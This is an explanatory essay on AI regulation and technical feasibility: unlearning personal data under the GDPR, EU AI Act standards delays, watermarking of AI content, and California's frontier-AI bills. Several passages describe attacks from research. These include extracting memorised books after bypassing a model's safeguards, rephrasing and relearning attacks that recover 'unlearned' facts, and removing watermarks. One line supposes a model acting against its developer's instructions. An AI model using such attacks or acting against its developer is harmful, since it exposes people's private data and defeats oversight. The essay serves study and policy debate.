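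Much simpler models allow exact removal. Suppose a model consists only of the average income of 100 people, which is 30,000, so their incomes total 3,000,000. To remove someone who earned 50,000, the developer subtracts her income and divides the remaining 2,950,000 by 99. The result, about 29,798, is exactly what the average would have been without her. This doesn't work for a language model because each change to its parameters during training depends on all the earlier ones. If someone's post changed the parameters at step 1,000, every later step started from a slightly different place, so reversing that one change at the end would not produce the model that the developer would have got without the post.

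Even so, models retain some training text almost intact, which researchers call memorisation. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues gave four commercial models the opening words of a book and repeatedly asked them to continue. Without bypassing any safeguards, they recovered 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel nearly word for word from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 95.8% of it, but only after they bypassed its safeguards, and GPT-4.1 produced 4%. Most attempts on eleven books still in copyright recovered a tenth of the text or less. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found similar variation across 200 books and 14 models that anyone can download. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B appeared to have memorised most of several books.

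These results don't show that a model would reproduce the woman's phone number, because a famous novel appears on the web in many copies and quotations, while a forum post may appear only once. But a model could still reproduce the number. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to print a real person's name, email address, phone number and postal address, although these appeared together in only one training document.

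*What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) tested 15 models for facts about 200 people. The test compared the probability a model assigned to a true sentence, such as one giving a person's occupation, with the probability it assigned to the same sentence with a false occupation. If the true version was consistently more probable, the model had probably learned the fact. Larger models had learned more, and all the models had learned more about people with a larger presence on the web. Private people are therefore safer than celebrities, but neither group can easily find out what a model has learned about them.

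### Whether a model contains personal data

The right to erasure covers only personal data, so a developer could refuse to change a model that contained none. In July 2024 the data protection authority of Hamburg argued in a discussion paper that language models contain no personal data, because they store fragments of words and the statistical relations between them, which do not identify anyone. On this view, the woman could demand erasure from the training data and object to what a chatbot wrote about her, but she could not demand changes to the model. Hamburg also concluded that a company could lawfully use a model even if the developer had trained it unlawfully. Staufer notes that Denmark's authority also held that models do not store personal data.

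The EDPB took a different position in its Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024, writing that models trained on personal data "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous". A developer that claims its model is anonymous must show that people using any reasonably likely means are very unlikely to extract personal data from the parameters or obtain them through queries. Whether a model counts as anonymous therefore depends on the model and the evidence. In practical advice published in 2025, France's CNIL prefers retraining but accepts other measures, such as filters, if retraining would be disproportionate.

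Hamburg's argument about fragments is too broad, because it would also apply to a compressed customer list, which contains no readable names but is clearly personal data. The comparison is imperfect, since decompression reliably restores the whole file, while a model reproduces only some of its training text and mixes it with inventions. That difference is a good reason to decide case by case whether a model contains personal data, as the EDPB does.

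Courts have faced a similar question in copyright law. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, after ChatGPT reproduced song lyrics in response to simple requests. Ahmed and colleagues report that the court treated both the lyrics memorised in the model and those in its answers as infringing copies, and that the ruling was under appeal when they wrote. A week earlier the High Court in London had ruled against the picture agency Getty Images, finding that an image generator was not itself an infringing copy because it did not store Getty's pictures. The facts differed, since the Munich court had found that the model could reproduce the lyrics.

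Neither ruling decides what the GDPR means. Copyright protects a particular wording or picture, while data protection covers any information about an identifiable person. A model could contain information about the woman's illness without containing any sentence from her post. Still, if other courts follow the one in Munich, developers will find it harder to argue that a model contains only statistics.

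### False statements about people

In April 2024 the privacy organisation noyb complained to the Austrian data protection authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date. It could block answers that mentioned the person's name, but this would also have blocked all other information about them.

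A second complaint, filed in Norway in March 2025, concerned a man with no public profile who had asked ChatGPT who he was. ChatGPT falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons and was serving 21 years in prison, but it correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. ChatGPT later began to search the web when asked such questions and stopped repeating the story, but noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model.

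Deleting training data would not have helped the Norwegian man, because presumably no document called him a murderer. The model produced a plausible story from patterns in texts about other people. Retraining it without the few pages that did mention him might even make it more likely to invent false claims about him, because it would have fewer true facts to draw on.

Correcting personal data in a trained AI model is a clearer case of technical infeasibility than erasing it. Article 16 of the GDPR gives people a right to have false data about them corrected, but no available method makes a model reliably accurate about everyone. Researchers can edit single facts by changing a small set of parameters, though the edit often fails when someone rephrases the question, or it changes the model's answers about related facts.

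Blocking a name is a crude substitute for removing personal data from a model. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off its answer whenever it was about to write one of a handful of names. One belonged to an Australian mayor whom it had falsely linked to bribery. The block also affected everyone who shared his name.

### Training again, in whole or in part

A developer that wants to be sure the woman's post no longer influences the model can remove it from the training data and train a new model from the start. Training a leading model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and retraining only works if the developer finds every copy of the post. Bogen and colleagues point out that the scope of a request can also be unclear. If someone asks a developer to remove her photographs from an image generator, the request may or may not cover family pictures, or pictures in which she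 is in the background.

In 2019, Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training, which removes data with less computation than full retraining. The developer splits the training data into parts, called shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' answers, for example by a vote. To erase a record, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it.

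With 20 equal shards, one request costs 5% of a full retraining, so handling 20 requests one at a time would cost as much as retraining everything. The developer can save money by collecting the requests and retraining each affected shard once. The chance that a random request misses a given shard is 0.95, so the chance that all 20 miss it is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. On average, the 20 requests therefore affect about 64% of the shards, or roughly 13. With 100 requests, the figure is over 99%, which leaves almost no saving over full retraining.

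Slicing reduces the computation further. The developer adds each shard's data in stages and saves a copy of the model after every stage. If a record first appeared in the eighth of ten stages that each take the same computation, the developer can go back to the copy from the seventh and repeat only the last three. This reduces the computation for that request from 5% to 1.5% of a full retraining.

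The calculation holds only if each person's data are in one shard, which is realistic for a shop's customer records but not for text from the web. If ten pages mention the woman and the developer has spread them at random, they will be in about eight of the 20 shards on average, since each shard has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40 chance of containing at least one of them. The developer could reduce that number by grouping pages about the same person, if it could identify them.

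SISA also lowers quality, because each model learns from only a twentieth of the data, and language models improve greatly with more. Developers cannot apply it to a model already trained in the usual way, and Bogen and colleagues consider such methods very expensive at the scale of today's language models. FlexOlmo, a language model that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, comes closer to a practical version. Its developers trained separate components on separate collections of text, and whoever runs the model can leave a component out. This helps a newspaper that wants to withdraw its archive, but not a person whose name is in several collections.

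So erasing personal data from a model is rarely strictly impossible. Retraining without the data meets the requirement, at least for data the developer can find. The usual obstacles are the cost of retraining and an earlier decision to train on all the data together.

### Can the removed data be recovered?

Most research on machine unlearning looks for ways to avoid retraining the model from scratch. A common approach is to train the model briefly to make true answers about a person less likely, while also training it on other material to preserve its abilities. Some methods instead reward the model for giving plausible alternative answers. This could leave a real person worse off, because those answers may be false statements about them.

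Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, tested four such methods on a small, 3-billion-parameter version of Llama. They first trained it on 4,000 questions and answers about 200 authors, whom they had invented so that the model could not have learned about them elsewhere. Then they tried to remove what it had learned about two of them, who accounted for 40 of the questions. Several of the methods scored above 0.91 out of 1 on a standard measure of how closely the resulting model behaves like one trained without those two authors.

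Next, a second model asked the questions in eight less direct ways and tried again after failures. A third model graded how much of the true answer came out. The attempts succeeded in 72.8% to 84.3% of cases, depending on the method, compared with 87.5% for the model before any unlearning. Simply asking the questions in seven other languages recovered only about 3%.

These figures probably overstate the failure. A fairly small leak counted as a successful attack, and when the researchers checked ten of the grader's decisions by hand, they agreed with seven. One of the eight kinds of attack used multiple-choice questions, so some attacks would have succeeded even against a model that had never seen data about the authors. If 10% of attacks succeeded against such a model, the four methods achieved almost nothing, but if 70% did, the methods worked fairly well. Either way, a good score on the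 standard measure is weak evidence that nobody can recover the data.

Another test briefly retrains the treated model on the data it was meant to forget. If the model relearns the facts much faster than a fresh model could learn them, the method hid them rather than removing them. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that models treated with several common methods quickly recovered what they had lost. Its own method resisted better, though not as well as full retraining. *BLADE* (2026) found that a single round of this training weakened both its own method and the strongest rival. But a technique in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reduced how much came back, even compared with models that had initially lost about as much.

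This second test is less alarming than it sounds for the woman with the forum post, because anyone who has her post to train on can already read about her illness. The test matters mainly as evidence that information is still in the parameters, where someone with a better method might find it.

### What unlearning can't promise

Bogen and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which better methods would not remove. People use "unlearning" to mean both removing the influence of training data from a model and keeping certain content out of its answers, but neither guarantees the other.

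A filter or a short round of extra training may stop a model from printing the woman's phone number while leaving the number in its parameters, which is not enough if the law requires the developer to remove the data. A developer can also retrain the model without her post and still have one that reveals her illness. If a user types in her age, her district and the medicines she takes, the model can work out her diagnosis because it has learned from other people's texts what those medicines treat. Similarly, an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures could still draw something close to Mickey Mouse, because the pictures included photographs people had taken of him at Disney's parks.

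Unlearning can also damage knowledge the developer wanted to keep, since removing one set of facts may change the model's answers to seemingly unrelated questions. Bogen and colleagues doubt that unlearning will ever fully satisfy the law and want judges and legislators to treat it as an imperfect best effort. Several of them work for Google and Microsoft, which would have to comply with any unlearning rules, but many others work at universities, and anyone can check the argument.

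Article 17 of the GDPR obliges a controller to erase a person's data, but not to prevent others from working out the same facts from other sources. Suppose a model is retrained without a woman's medical records, and a user still gets it to guess her diagnosis. The guess is new personal data, and whoever produces or stores it may have duties of their own. Retraining would then satisfy the law without giving her the secrecy she probably wanted.

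### Filters and orders to delete a model

Most developers rely on filters, which check a question or an answer and block it if it contains certain information. Search engines have handled erasure similarly since 2014, when the Court of Justice held that people could ask Google to remove some links from the results for their name, though the linked pages stay online. Google receives requests covering an average of about 47,000 links a month, according to Staufer, so such suppression is feasible on a large scale.

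Blocking personal data is harder for a language model than for a search engine, which can drop a single web address. A chatbot can express the same fact in many ways, so a filter that looks for a woman's name will miss an answer that calls her "the forum user from Leeds". The developer also has to keep a list of the people and facts it blocks, and that list is itself sensitive. If the developer has published the model's parameters, anyone can download them and run the model without the filter.

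At the other extreme, a regulator can order a company to destroy the model. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) did this in 2021 to Everalbum, a photo storage company that had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition and had kept pictures after customers closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete the pictures and the models it had built with them. In 2022 a settlement required the company formerly known as Weight Watchers to delete algorithms derived from data it had collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had to delete face recognition models that had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters.

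The FTC's orders show that deletion is a practical remedy for a specialised model built on unlawfully collected data. They are a weaker precedent for language models, because each order responded to large-scale misconduct rather than one person's request, and few people outside the company lost anything they needed. Bogen and colleagues describe deleting a whole model at one person's request as an extreme reading of the right to erasure, and the same is true of the EDPB's suggestion that a company might have to delete a whole blockchain. The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 allows authorities to order the deletion of an unlawfully trained model, but only if this is proportionate.

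### The EU's proposed exception

In the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments proposed on 19 November 2025, the European Commission seeks to change the GDPR to account for some of these difficulties. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes one change, a new article that would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. This legal basis lets a company use personal data without consent if its reasons outweigh the interests of the people concerned.

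Another change deals with sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or sexual orientation. Article 9 of the GDPR bans the use of such data unless an exception applies, for example explicit consent. A developer that copies billions of web pages will inevitably collect some, including the woman's account of her illness. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a February draft based on the Commission's proposal, would add an exception for sensitive data that remains despite efforts to avoid it. The developer would have to take measures to avoid collecting sensitive data and remove any it finds in the training data or the model. If removal "requires disproportionate effort", the developer would instead have to prevent the data from being used to produce answers or reaching third parties.

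This is a generous feasibility clause. The preamble's main example is a case where removal would mean "re-engineering the AI system or AI model". Reliably removing data from a language model nearly always means retraining it, so the exception would probably apply in most cases. The duty to protect the data is stricter, because the draft requires developers to protect it "effectively" and "in any event". Some developers might also fail to meet this duty, because filters and unlearning methods can fail under attack.

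The clause would not change Article 17, which obliges a company to erase a person's data if she successfully objects to its use under Article 21. People have that right to object when a company relies on legitimate interest. The woman could therefore object to the use of her post, and if she succeeded, the developer would have to erase it, with no feasibility clause to excuse it. A developer would presumably argue that Parliament and the member states cannot have meant to excuse it from removing sensitive data but not from removing a phone number. The draft does not settle this, so the courts would have to.

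On 21 October 2026 the member states agreed on their negotiating position in the Council. According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), they kept the article on legitimate interest, now numbered 88bis, and added that safeguards and the right to object apply to all uses of personal data for AI, whatever the legal basis. Sensitive data may be in the training data only as an incidental residue. A company that finds such data must delete it or, if deletion is not technically possible, keep it out of answers and away from third parties. How far this exception extends will depend on whether the final law refers to impossibility or, like the February draft, to disproportionate effort.

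Two days later, noyb published *AI* (2026), a statement in which its founder, Max Schrems, calls the position "a digital expropriation of Europeans". The organisation argues that the new article would make almost any use of personal data lawful as long as it happened "in the context of AI", even for people who have never used an AI company's products and for messages they wrote decades ago. It dismisses the added safeguards as only repeating existing duties.

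Cornelißen, by contrast, expects that companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned, because the existing rule on legitimate interest requires it. If so, the article would change little. *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a February press release on the joint opinion of the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, called a special provision in the Commission's version unnecessary because developers can already rely on legitimate interest in some cases. The two bodies welcomed the aim of the exception for sensitive data but asked for a clearer scope and for safeguards throughout a model's life. Still, noyb's worry has some basis, since a court could take a special article on AI as a sign that the legislature wanted companies to win more often.

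None of this is law yet. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027, as Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. The final negotiations can start only after that. The groups in Parliament were still far apart in early October, according to Ströbele Romero (2026) in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*.

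### How the three responses apply to a model

The proposed exception changes the rule, which is better than silently not enforcing it, because developers would still have to search for sensitive data and block what they could not remove. Some supporters of reform think the Council's approach is too timid. In *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, Barczentewicz (2026) complained in June that the Council was leaving too much to the regulators whose strict readings had made reform necessary. The larger weakness is that the exception has no end date, so a developer that once found retraining disproportionate could keep saying so for as long as it used the model.

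An end date would be fairly easy to add, because developers replace their models often. They could keep a list of successful erasure requests and leave those data out of the next training run, as OpenAI says it does, at little extra cost. If they also had to retire the old model by a fixed date, the woman's wait would resemble the one the UK allows for backups, although the old model would stay in use in the meantime. Developers would also have to watch for her data in text written by older models, which they often use to help train new ones.

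Stopping the use could mean deleting the model, as in the FTC's cases. For a general-purpose model with hundreds of millions of users, an authority is unlikely to go that far over one forum post, and the developer knows it. A narrower ban would be more credible. An authority could allow the model to write code and summarise documents but bar the developer from letting it answer questions about private individuals from memory. This would also have protected the Norwegian man, without requiring a list of blocked names. However, a model can't always distinguish private individuals from public figures, and people would lose some harmless answers.

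A technology-forcing rule would need a deadline and a test. Researchers already have a reasonable standard, under which an attacker should learn no more about the woman from the treated model than from one trained without her post. Regulators couldn't check this for every large model, because the comparison requires the retraining that developers want to avoid. But they could require developers to prove a method on smaller models first. Regulators would also have to keep changing the attacks used in the test, or developers might tune their methods to it, as diesel engine makers did.

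The rule should also require only the removal of her data's influence. If it required that a model never reveal her illness, whatever the prompt, no deadline would make compliance possible, because even a model retrained without her post can sometimes infer her illness.

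## Should AI rules wait for the means to comply?

The exception under negotiation for sensitive data would weaken a duty that developers can't fully meet. For high-risk AI systems, the EU left the AI Act's duties mostly unchanged but moved their start dates.

High-risk systems fall into two groups. Annex III of the act lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and marking exams. Annex I lists products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices, and AI used as a safety component in them can be high-risk. Companies that provide high-risk systems must manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs, make human oversight possible and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III and 2 August 2027 for Annex I.

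### What a harmonised standard does

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. The AI Act requires the software to be appropriately accurate but gives no figure or test. EU product law has often worked this way since 1985. The legislation sets essential requirements, and the Commission asks European standards organisations to write the technical details.

The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, explains that the Commission reviews a finished standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that then follows this harmonised standard has a "presumption of conformity", which means an authority must assume that the ranking software meets the requirements the standard covers, unless it can show otherwise.

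The company can ignore the standard and prove compliance in its own way, but it then has to choose its own tests and defend them, possibly before authorities in several countries that disagree with each other.

### Two missed deadlines and a fixed date

The Commission asked two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the AI standards in May 2023, more than a year before the final act appeared, so their experts started work while the law's text could still change. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that they missed the first deadline of April 2025. In June the Commission extended it to August 2025, and they missed that too. Euronews (2025) had already reported in April that the standards would not be ready until 2026.

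CEN and CENELEC then cut some stages from their procedure and gave the most delayed drafts to a smaller group. According to the law firm CMS, several members of the technical committee warned that this could undermine consensus.

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed that the duties start only after it had confirmed that enough standards, specifications or guidelines existed for meeting them (*Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2025). The duties would start six months after confirmation for Annex III, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest. For Annex I they would start twelve months after confirmation, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest. If the Commission had confirmed this on 1 January 2027, for example, the ranking software would have had to comply from 1 July.

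Parliament and the member states dropped this mechanism. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July 2026, sets fixed starting dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It came into force on 27 July, six days before the Annex III duties would have started. Companies now know when their duties start, but the longest delay the Commission proposed applies to all of them, even if the standards arrive early.

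The postponement also widens a lasting exemption, adding 16 months of new Annex III products to it. A system already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply is covered only if its design later changes significantly. If the company first sells its ranking software in November 2027, it can keep selling identical copies for years without meeting the requirements. Only systems meant for public authorities have a deadline to comply, 2 August 2030. Many products will lose the exemption because AI companies update them often, but the companies can dispute which changes are significant.

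By late October 2026, the AI Act had one harmonised standard, EN 18286, which covers quality management, meaning how a company organises, documents and checks its work. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced in July that it "changes everything", but the standard gained legal effect only in October, when the Commission published its reference (on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert). It mainly helps companies comply with Article 17 of the act and does not specify how accurate a company's ranking software has to be.

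### Was the obstacle technical?

According to the regulation, the delay is due to late standards, late guidance and late national authorities. The last two causes are clearly institutional. Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* reports that the Commission missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk, and that several member states had not yet named the authorities that would enforce the act.

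In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, Caroli (2025), who took part in the negotiations on the act for the European Parliament, considers the missing authorities the more serious problem. She points out that the law can apply without standards, which are voluntary, but not without anyone to enforce it. Article 41 of the act also lets the Commission substitute its own "common specifications" when the standards organisations fail to deliver, and these give companies the same presumption of conformity. The Commission has started drafting fallback guidelines instead, according to CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*.

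Part of the difficulty is scientific, though. To measure how accurate the ranking software is, the company needs to know which applicants would have done the job well, but it can observe the performance only of those it hired. More meetings between experts can't solve this problem, but a good standard could still specify how companies should estimate the error and what they should disclose about it.

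Other duties could have started without any new science. A company can already keep logs, write technical documentation and name a person to supervise the software, but the regulation postponed these duties along with the rest. Uncertainty about which systems count as high-risk was a reason to delay these duties too, but a weaker one for recruitment software, because Annex III lists it explicitly.

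In the same regulation, the EU banned AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban also covers a general image generator if such images are a foreseeable result and its provider has not taken "reasonable and adequate" safety measures. Although no harmonised standard defines those words, the ban has applied since 2 December 2026, about four months after the regulation came into force. So lawmakers were willing to apply an imprecise rule quickly when they thought the harm was serious enough.

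### Demands that lawmakers softened before adoption

Lawmakers can also correct an excessive demand while they are still drafting. Article 10 of the AI Act that the Commission proposed in 2021 would have required the data for training and testing high-risk systems to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete".

Hardly any large dataset could have met this demand. That same year, Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller examined ten datasets commonly used to test AI models and estimated that, on average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. In ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, they estimated that about 6% of the 50,000 test images were mislabelled, or roughly 3,000.

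In December 2022 the member states added the words "to the best extent possible" to the draft. Parliament preferred to require companies to vet their data for errors. The final article requires data to be "sufficiently representative" and, to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose.

This turns a duty to achieve a result into something closer to a duty to try, and an authority can check how a company looked for errors. But it makes a breach harder to prove for a person whose application the software ranked badly because of a wrong label, since the error alone is no longer enough. It also leaves standards experts to work out what the best possible extent is.

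China made a similar correction in three months. In April 2023 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules for generative AI services offered to the public. The draft required generated content to be true and accurate, and required providers to guarantee the accuracy of their training data. If a model produced forbidden content, the provider would have had three months to train it not to do so again. Language models sometimes produce plausible falsehoods, so no provider could have promised to comply.

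The final rules, published in July and in force since 15 August 2023, require providers to take effective measures to improve the training data and make the generated content more accurate and reliable. A provider must still correct a model that produces illegal content, for example by training it further, but the rules no longer set a three-month limit.

Although the regulator softened some requirements, the final rules still ban content that incites subversion of the state, along with "false and harmful information". No provider can guarantee that a model will never produce either. In February 2024 a Chinese standards committee made the ban easier to test. Its technical document asks providers to check that a model refuses at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. China applied an absolute rule six months before it supplied a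 measurable version, and in the meantime companies had to guess what would satisfy the regulator.

### Marking AI-generated content

The EU did not wait for perfect tools before requiring AI-generated content to be marked. Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can recognise them as artificial. The requirement has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. The Commission wanted to give systems already on the market six more months, but the final regulation gave them four, until 2 December 2026.

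The article's marking duty has a feasibility clause, as do several duties in the GDPR. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", taking account of cost, the type of content and the state of the art. The clause limits how good the marking has to be but doesn't remove the duty to mark, so a provider that marks nothing is in breach, though one whose marks sometimes fail may not be.

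A code of practice is meant to fill in the details. Under its first draft, which the Commission published in December 2025, no single technique is sufficient, and providers should combine several, mainly signed metadata and invisible watermarks. Such a code has little legal force, and following it gives a company no presumption of conformity. The marking duty therefore started without legal certainty, although the lack of such certainty was a reason to postpone the high-risk duties.

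Metadata is information attached to a file, such as a signed note naming the AI system that made it. It can hold a lot of detail, but a screenshot doesn't copy it, and many platforms delete it. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with such a note to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was artificial, in a description they had to open.

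Copied and pasted text has no file to carry metadata, so the mark has to be in the choice of words. In 2023 John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published a method that works roughly as follows. Before a language model picks each word, a program uses the previous word and a secret key to divide the vocabulary at random into a green half and a red half. It then makes the green words slightly more likely. Readers notice little, because several words usually fit. Anyone with the key can check for the mark by repeating the divisions and counting the green words.

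A person writing 200 words without the key would use about 100 green ones, but the marked model might use 140. A person would have less than a one in ten million chance of reaching 140 by accident, so a text with that many almost certainly came from the model.

If a student replaces four in ten words at random, a word still counts as evidence only if both it and the word before it survive, because the previous word determines the colours. That holds for 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the words. These are still green 70% of the time and the rest are green half the time, which gives about 114 green words in total. About one in 35 human-written texts would score at least as high, so a teacher who relied on the score would accuse many honest students.

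The mark is much easier to detect in longer texts. If the student made the same changes to a text of 2,000 words, about 1,144 would be green, and a person would almost never reach that number by chance. In a later experiment, Kirchenbauer and colleagues asked people to paraphrase marked text thoroughly. The detector then needed about 800 tokens (words or parts of words) on average to recognise it, with a false alarm rate of one in 100,000. An essay is long enough for that, but a social media post is not. The method also works badly for computer code and short factual answers, where the model has little choice of words.

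OpenAI said in 2024 that its text watermark withstood local changes such as paraphrasing, but that people could get around it by translating the text or rewriting it with another model. It had not released the watermark, partly because it worried about the effect on people who use its models to write in a second language. Google had already built a text watermark into Gemini. It compared ratings of about 20 million answers with and without the watermark and found no noticeable loss of quality.

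Image watermarks usually survive cropping and compression, but not always a deliberate attack. In 2025 Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner at the University of Waterloo presented UnMarker, a program that removes watermarks without information about how they work. After an UnMarker attack, even the most resistant scheme they tested detected only 43% of its own images.

It may be impossible to make a mark that nobody can remove. Hanlin Zhang and colleagues proved in 2023 that it is impossible if the attacker can tell whether a picture or text is still good and can make small random changes that usually keep it so. By repeating such changes, the attacker eventually reaches a version that is just as good and has no mark. These assumptions are plausible for many uses, so a rule that required an unremovable mark would probably be impossible to meet, a problem the feasibility clause avoids.

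However, most people who share AI-generated pictures don't attack the watermark. The main problem with their pictures has been that providers did not add one. Bram Rijsbosch, Gijs van Dijck and Konrad Kollnig examined 50 widely used image generators before the duty applied and found adequate machine-readable marks in only 38%. A deadline can fix that because the technology already exists. It will do less about models that people run on their own computers, because users can often switch the marking off.

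### What waiting saves and what it costs

The best argument for postponing the high-risk duties is that companies might otherwise have to comply twice. The company with the ranking software could have built a testing programme in 2026 around its own reading of the act, then found in 2027 that the standard required different tests. Redoing the work would be harder for a firm with ten employees than for a large bank, though banks also welcomed the delay (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*). Authorities in different countries might also have enforced the same vague words differently.

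A flawed watermark is easier to correct, since the provider can often improve it in the next update. The case for waiting is therefore stronger for accuracy tests than for marking. It is weakest for logs and documentation, which the company would probably need under any standard.

The Commission estimated that its whole package would save between 297 and 433 million euros, but it made no comparable estimate of what people would lose during the delay. It did no impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical and saw no options worth comparing. Caroli disputes this because some of the amendments reopened hard-won political compromises. An applicant whom faulty software rejects in early 2027 still has rights under data protection and discrimination law. However, the software's maker has no duty under the AI Act to test it properly first, and the applicant's right to an explanation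 under Article 86 may also be in doubt.

Delay can also reward those who cause it. Caroli wrote that the Commission's proposal would give companies every reason to slow the standards down, because their duties would then start later. Companies have some ability to do so. In January 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory found that just over half the members of the committee drafting the AI standards worked for companies or consultancies. This does not show that anyone stalled, and companies also supply much of the technical knowledge. But outsiders have trouble judging whether anyone has, and in late November the European Ombudsman called on the Commission to make the process more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

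The fixed dates removed that incentive, since slow drafting no longer postpones anything automatically. But as in the dispute over American cloud services, the postponement still favoured companies that had waited over those that had prepared for August 2026. American railways got their last extension only if they had already installed the equipment for automatic braking, but the EU asked for no evidence of effort. It could have given the extra time only to companies that had a risk assessment and a testing plan.

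The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo also objects to the postponement, but she thinks the act demands too much of high-risk systems. In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she argues that new dates don't fix the faults in the act's design. The same standards are supposed to serve hospitals, police forces and schools, so a standard that works in one sector may mean little in another. Too few organisations are qualified to assess products that fall under several EU laws at once. A company that could not comply because a standard was missing may still be waiting for it when the new date arrives.

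She is right that setting a later date does not produce standards. But "frozen" is too strong, because one standard has arrived since the summer and others are on their way. Most of her examples also concern rules that are unclear or hard to apply, which is a reason to make them more precise rather than less demanding. Where a demand is excessive, lawmakers can rewrite it. The first version of the data-quality duty was excessive, and more time would not have made large datasets free of errors.

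Several of the remaining standards are not due until April 2027, according to CADE. Companies would then have about eight months to apply them before the Annex III duties start, minus the time the Commission takes to review each standard and publish its reference, which was about three months for EN 18286.

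## Can anyone prove that an advanced AI system is safe?

The missing EU standards concern systems with a known purpose, such as ranking job applicants. The most capable general-purpose models can do many different tasks, such as writing software, explaining chemistry and working for hours as agents that act on computers without a person approving each action. Lawmakers worry that such a model could help someone build a biological weapon or act against its developer's instructions, and some have wanted developers to show in advance that it won't do either.

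Mathematicians can prove that a small program always sorts a list of names alphabetically, because they can define the correct result exactly and follow every step of the program. For a large AI model, nobody has defined "causes no serious harm" that exactly for everything people may ask of it, and developers can't follow its steps. A law that required this kind of proof would be technically infeasible today, and even the most ambitious bill required less.

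### How California lowered its demand

State senator Scott Wiener introduced that bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, probably more than any developer had used by then. Before training such a model, a developer could declare that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have, or come close to having, a hazardous capability such as helping to create a weapon that could cause mass casualties. A developer that could not make the declaration could still train the model, but it needed safeguards, a way to shut the model down and a yearly certificate of compliance signed under penalty of perjury.

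The declaration required a developer to predict what a model larger than any before it could do. By summer, the bill instead required a safety plan giving "reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. In August, after AI companies objected, the legislature replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". It also dropped the threat of perjury and largely stopped the attorney general from seeking penalties before harm had happened or was imminent.

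Unlike assurance, which is about the model, care is about what the developer does. A developer that took every precaution a careful firm would take could satisfy a duty of care even if its model later contributed to a disaster. The final bill still demanded a result to some extent, because it forbade releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by cost and size rather than by how people used them, and said this could give the public a false sense of security. His main argument was not that the bill was impossible to obey.

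### Laws that hold developers to their own plans

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has applied since January 2026. It requires all developers of frontier models to publish a report on each new model and to tell the state about serious incidents, normally within 15 days. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law does not say how low the risk has to be, so a developer with a weak framework can comply by following it.

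New York's legislature was stricter at first. The version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a text much closer to California's before signing it that December. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the deadline for reporting an incident to 72 hours.

In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal framework that would copy these two laws and Illinois's SB 315, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. A company's support for a rule suggests that it already knows how to comply, though that doesn't make the rule worthless.

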